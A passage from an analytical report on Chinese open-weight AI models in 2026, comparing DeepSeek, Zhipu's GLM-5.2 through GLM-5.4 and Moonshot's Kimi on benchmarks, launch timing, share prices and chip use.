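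McGuire answers that a low price is irrelevant if DeepSeek cannot serve the model. This is a good objection to DeepSeek's business but a weaker one to Horowitz's argument, because anyone with enough chips can download V4 and run it. Later events slightly favour Horowitz. DeepSeek was still among the most-used developers on OpenRouter in July. Private investors do not seem to have been deterred either, as DeepSeek was reportedly seeking a valuation of $20 billion in April and $74 billion by August.

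### GLM-5.2 and the second "DeepSeek moment"

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to Coding Plan subscribers on Saturday 13 June and published the weights three days later. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that some American entrepreneurs and researchers called it a new "DeepSeek moment". Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used it all day and said it was the first open model good enough to be his "daily driver". Shen also reports that it was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

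GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5 but has a million-token context window. It scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, ahead of V4-Pro and MiniMax's M3, both at 44, and Kimi K2.6 at 43. Artificial Analysis found that it matched GPT-5.5 on a test of office work. Some of the improvement came from longer reasoning. GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

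CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but its tests show a much smaller lead over DeepSeek:

| Test | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a program in another language (PortBench, private) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Fix a real bug (SWE-bench Verified) | 73.6% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Solve hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
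| Answer science questions (FrontierScience) | 73.5% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Solve competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 95.7% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |

Apart from the hacking puzzles, the differences between GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are small enough to be due to chance. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but PortBench's results do not support that ranking. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind the American frontier and later put GLM-5.2 six months behind, but the later evaluation left out the abstract puzzles that V4-Pro had done badly on.

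GLM-5.2 was also lucky in its timing. The day before its release, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5, its most advanced public model, because the US government had ordered it to block foreign users. This showed developers abroad that they could lose an American model overnight, which made one they could download and keep more appealing. Price helped as well, since Zhipu charged about a tenth as much as Anthropic for a coding subscription, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

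Twelve days after the launch, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said GLM-5.2 was capturing Silicon Valley's attention, mostly as a warning. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

GLM-5.2 was closer to a DeepSeek moment than GLM-5 was, at least among programmers. It probably changed what some Americans expected of an open model.

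### GLM-5.3 and Ox Alpha

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, after spending a month giving GLM-5.2 more reinforcement learning on long tasks rather than training a new base model. The new model's score on the Intelligence Index rose to 60 in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, which uses a slightly later version of the index, 4.1.1. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, that effectively tied it with Moonshot's Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model.

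GLM-5.3 improved most at hacking. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's own run of the benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, so GLM-5.3 may have come close to a model that Anthropic had shown only to selected organisations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay offers limited protection because users can still remove the safeguards once the weights are released.

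Zhipu's shares nevertheless fell 3.6% on the day, and the launch got much less discussion in China than the previous ones. *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives several reasons. Coding and security interest a narrow audience, while many users had asked for a model that could see images. One developer found GLM-5.3 better than Kimi K3 at ordinary code, but its web pages had crooked buttons, which a model that could see its own work might have fixed. GLM-5.3 also had a lot of competition. Kimi K3 had come out in mid-July, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in early August, and the final version of V4-Pro at almost the same time as GLM-5.3.

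Another Zhipu model got far more use that month. In August an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that Zhipu had identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash. The model has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and accepts images and video. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*, it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points below GLM-5.3, and cost $0.09 per task, compared with $0.68 for GLM-5.3.

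Zhipu says that Ox Alpha handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Its daily average was about 260 times the 40 billion tokens that Pony Alpha, the disguised GLM-5, handled on its first day. Zhipu also says that the trial raised overall platform traffic by more than 20%. OpenRouter usually handled a little over 20 trillion tokens a week that month, so an extra 62 trillion would have raised its traffic by far more than 20%. The two claims are consistent only if most of the tokens went through OpenCode.

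The trial also tested whether Zhipu could serve a popular model. It ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese chips, the first time it had relied on them for so much traffic, and reports a cluster of more than 100,000 of them in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. If it used 100,000, each chip handled

$$\frac{62 \times 10^{12}}{6 \times 86{,}400 \times 100{,}000} \approx 1{,}200$$

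tokens a second. That is plausible, since cached text takes little work.

### What the dates can show

Zhipu's four flagship launches between February and August allow a rough comparison. The share price change for GLM-5 is for 12 February, when Zhipu announced the model in China. The changes after February come from TMTPost.

| Model | Launch | Gain on the Intelligence Index | Zhipu's shares on the day |
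|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February | 8 points (version 4.0) | +29% |
| GLM-5.1 | Late March for subscribers, April more widely | – | +11.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 11 points (version 4.1) | +32.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 9 points (version 4.1 to 4.1.1) | −3.6% |

GLM-5.2 was not launched near a holiday, but it did at least as well as GLM-5 on the stock market and better among American developers. Zhipu therefore did not need the holiday for a successful launch. The holiday could still have helped GLM-5, since nobody knows how the same model would have done in June.

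The share prices are a poor measure of this. On the Friday before GLM-5.2 came out, Zhipu's shares were 45% below their high two weeks earlier, as investors waited for the lock-up on early shareholders' stock to end, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). They closed the next Monday at about HK$1,457, still 27% below that high. Part of the jump may have been a rebound that any good news would have set off. The shares are also so volatile that their moves around the GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 launches could have happened in a week without a launch.

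Four launches are too few to show whether launch dates mattered, and only one of them, GLM-5, was near the holiday. GLM-5 ranked second by share price, but any given launch would rank in the top two half the time even if dates made no difference.

Crowding alone also can't explain why GLM-5.3 did worse, because February was more crowded, with six launches in six days, and GLM-5 did well. But GLM-5 came out near the start of that week, while GLM-5.3 followed two other flagships. Perhaps a company does best by launching early in a busy period, before people are tired of new models. That would give every company a reason to hurry before the holiday, whatever DeepSeek was doing.

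V4 came out in April to a flat reception, which seems to fit the theory that the holiday matters, but it was also two months later than people expected. In February it would not have competed with GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 would not have come out hours before it. A late model loses some of its lead in any season, and in V4's case that loss can't be separated from the effect of missing the holiday.

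This comparison covers models for developers, who can try a new one on any working day. The Lunar New Year timing mattered much more for the giveaways that brought tens of millions of people to Doubao and Qwen.

### The Chinese companies in late 2026

By the end of October Moonshot was ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on the 27th, with these results:

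| Model | Intelligence Index 5 | Code a maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 46% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 25.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | – | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 28% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | – | – |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights but had promised to do so by 4 November, according to 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's tied for first, although both scored below Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

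The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 behind on version 5. Much of the increase must come from the change in tests, because Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. CAISI had found the same pattern with V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which did best on public tests. Chinese companies may tune their models more closely to public tests, or their models may be weaker at the research and long coding jobs that the new index emphasises.

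The ranking is already out of date for MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax released M4 on 3 December. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November with vision and a million-token context window, but at first without benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). GLM-5.4 is a "loop transformer", which runs the same group of layers several times for each token. This requires more computation but no extra memory for the model's weights, which may suit Chinese chips, since Zhipu names memory as the chips' main limitation.

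Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion (罗, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). The figures it published to support looping came from a test model with 30 billion parameters (송, 2026, *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*), so the claim about the full-size model is still unproven. Zhipu plans to release GLM-5.4's weights after a safety check.

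DeepSeek is now one of several strong Chinese developers, but it still gets comparable results from smaller models. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4-Flash, it matched GLM-5.3 with fewer than two-fifths of the parameters. Competitors also still use DeepSeek's research. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu adopted manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which DeepSeek had used in V4. These widen the channel that carries information between layers while keeping the signal from growing out of control in a deep network.
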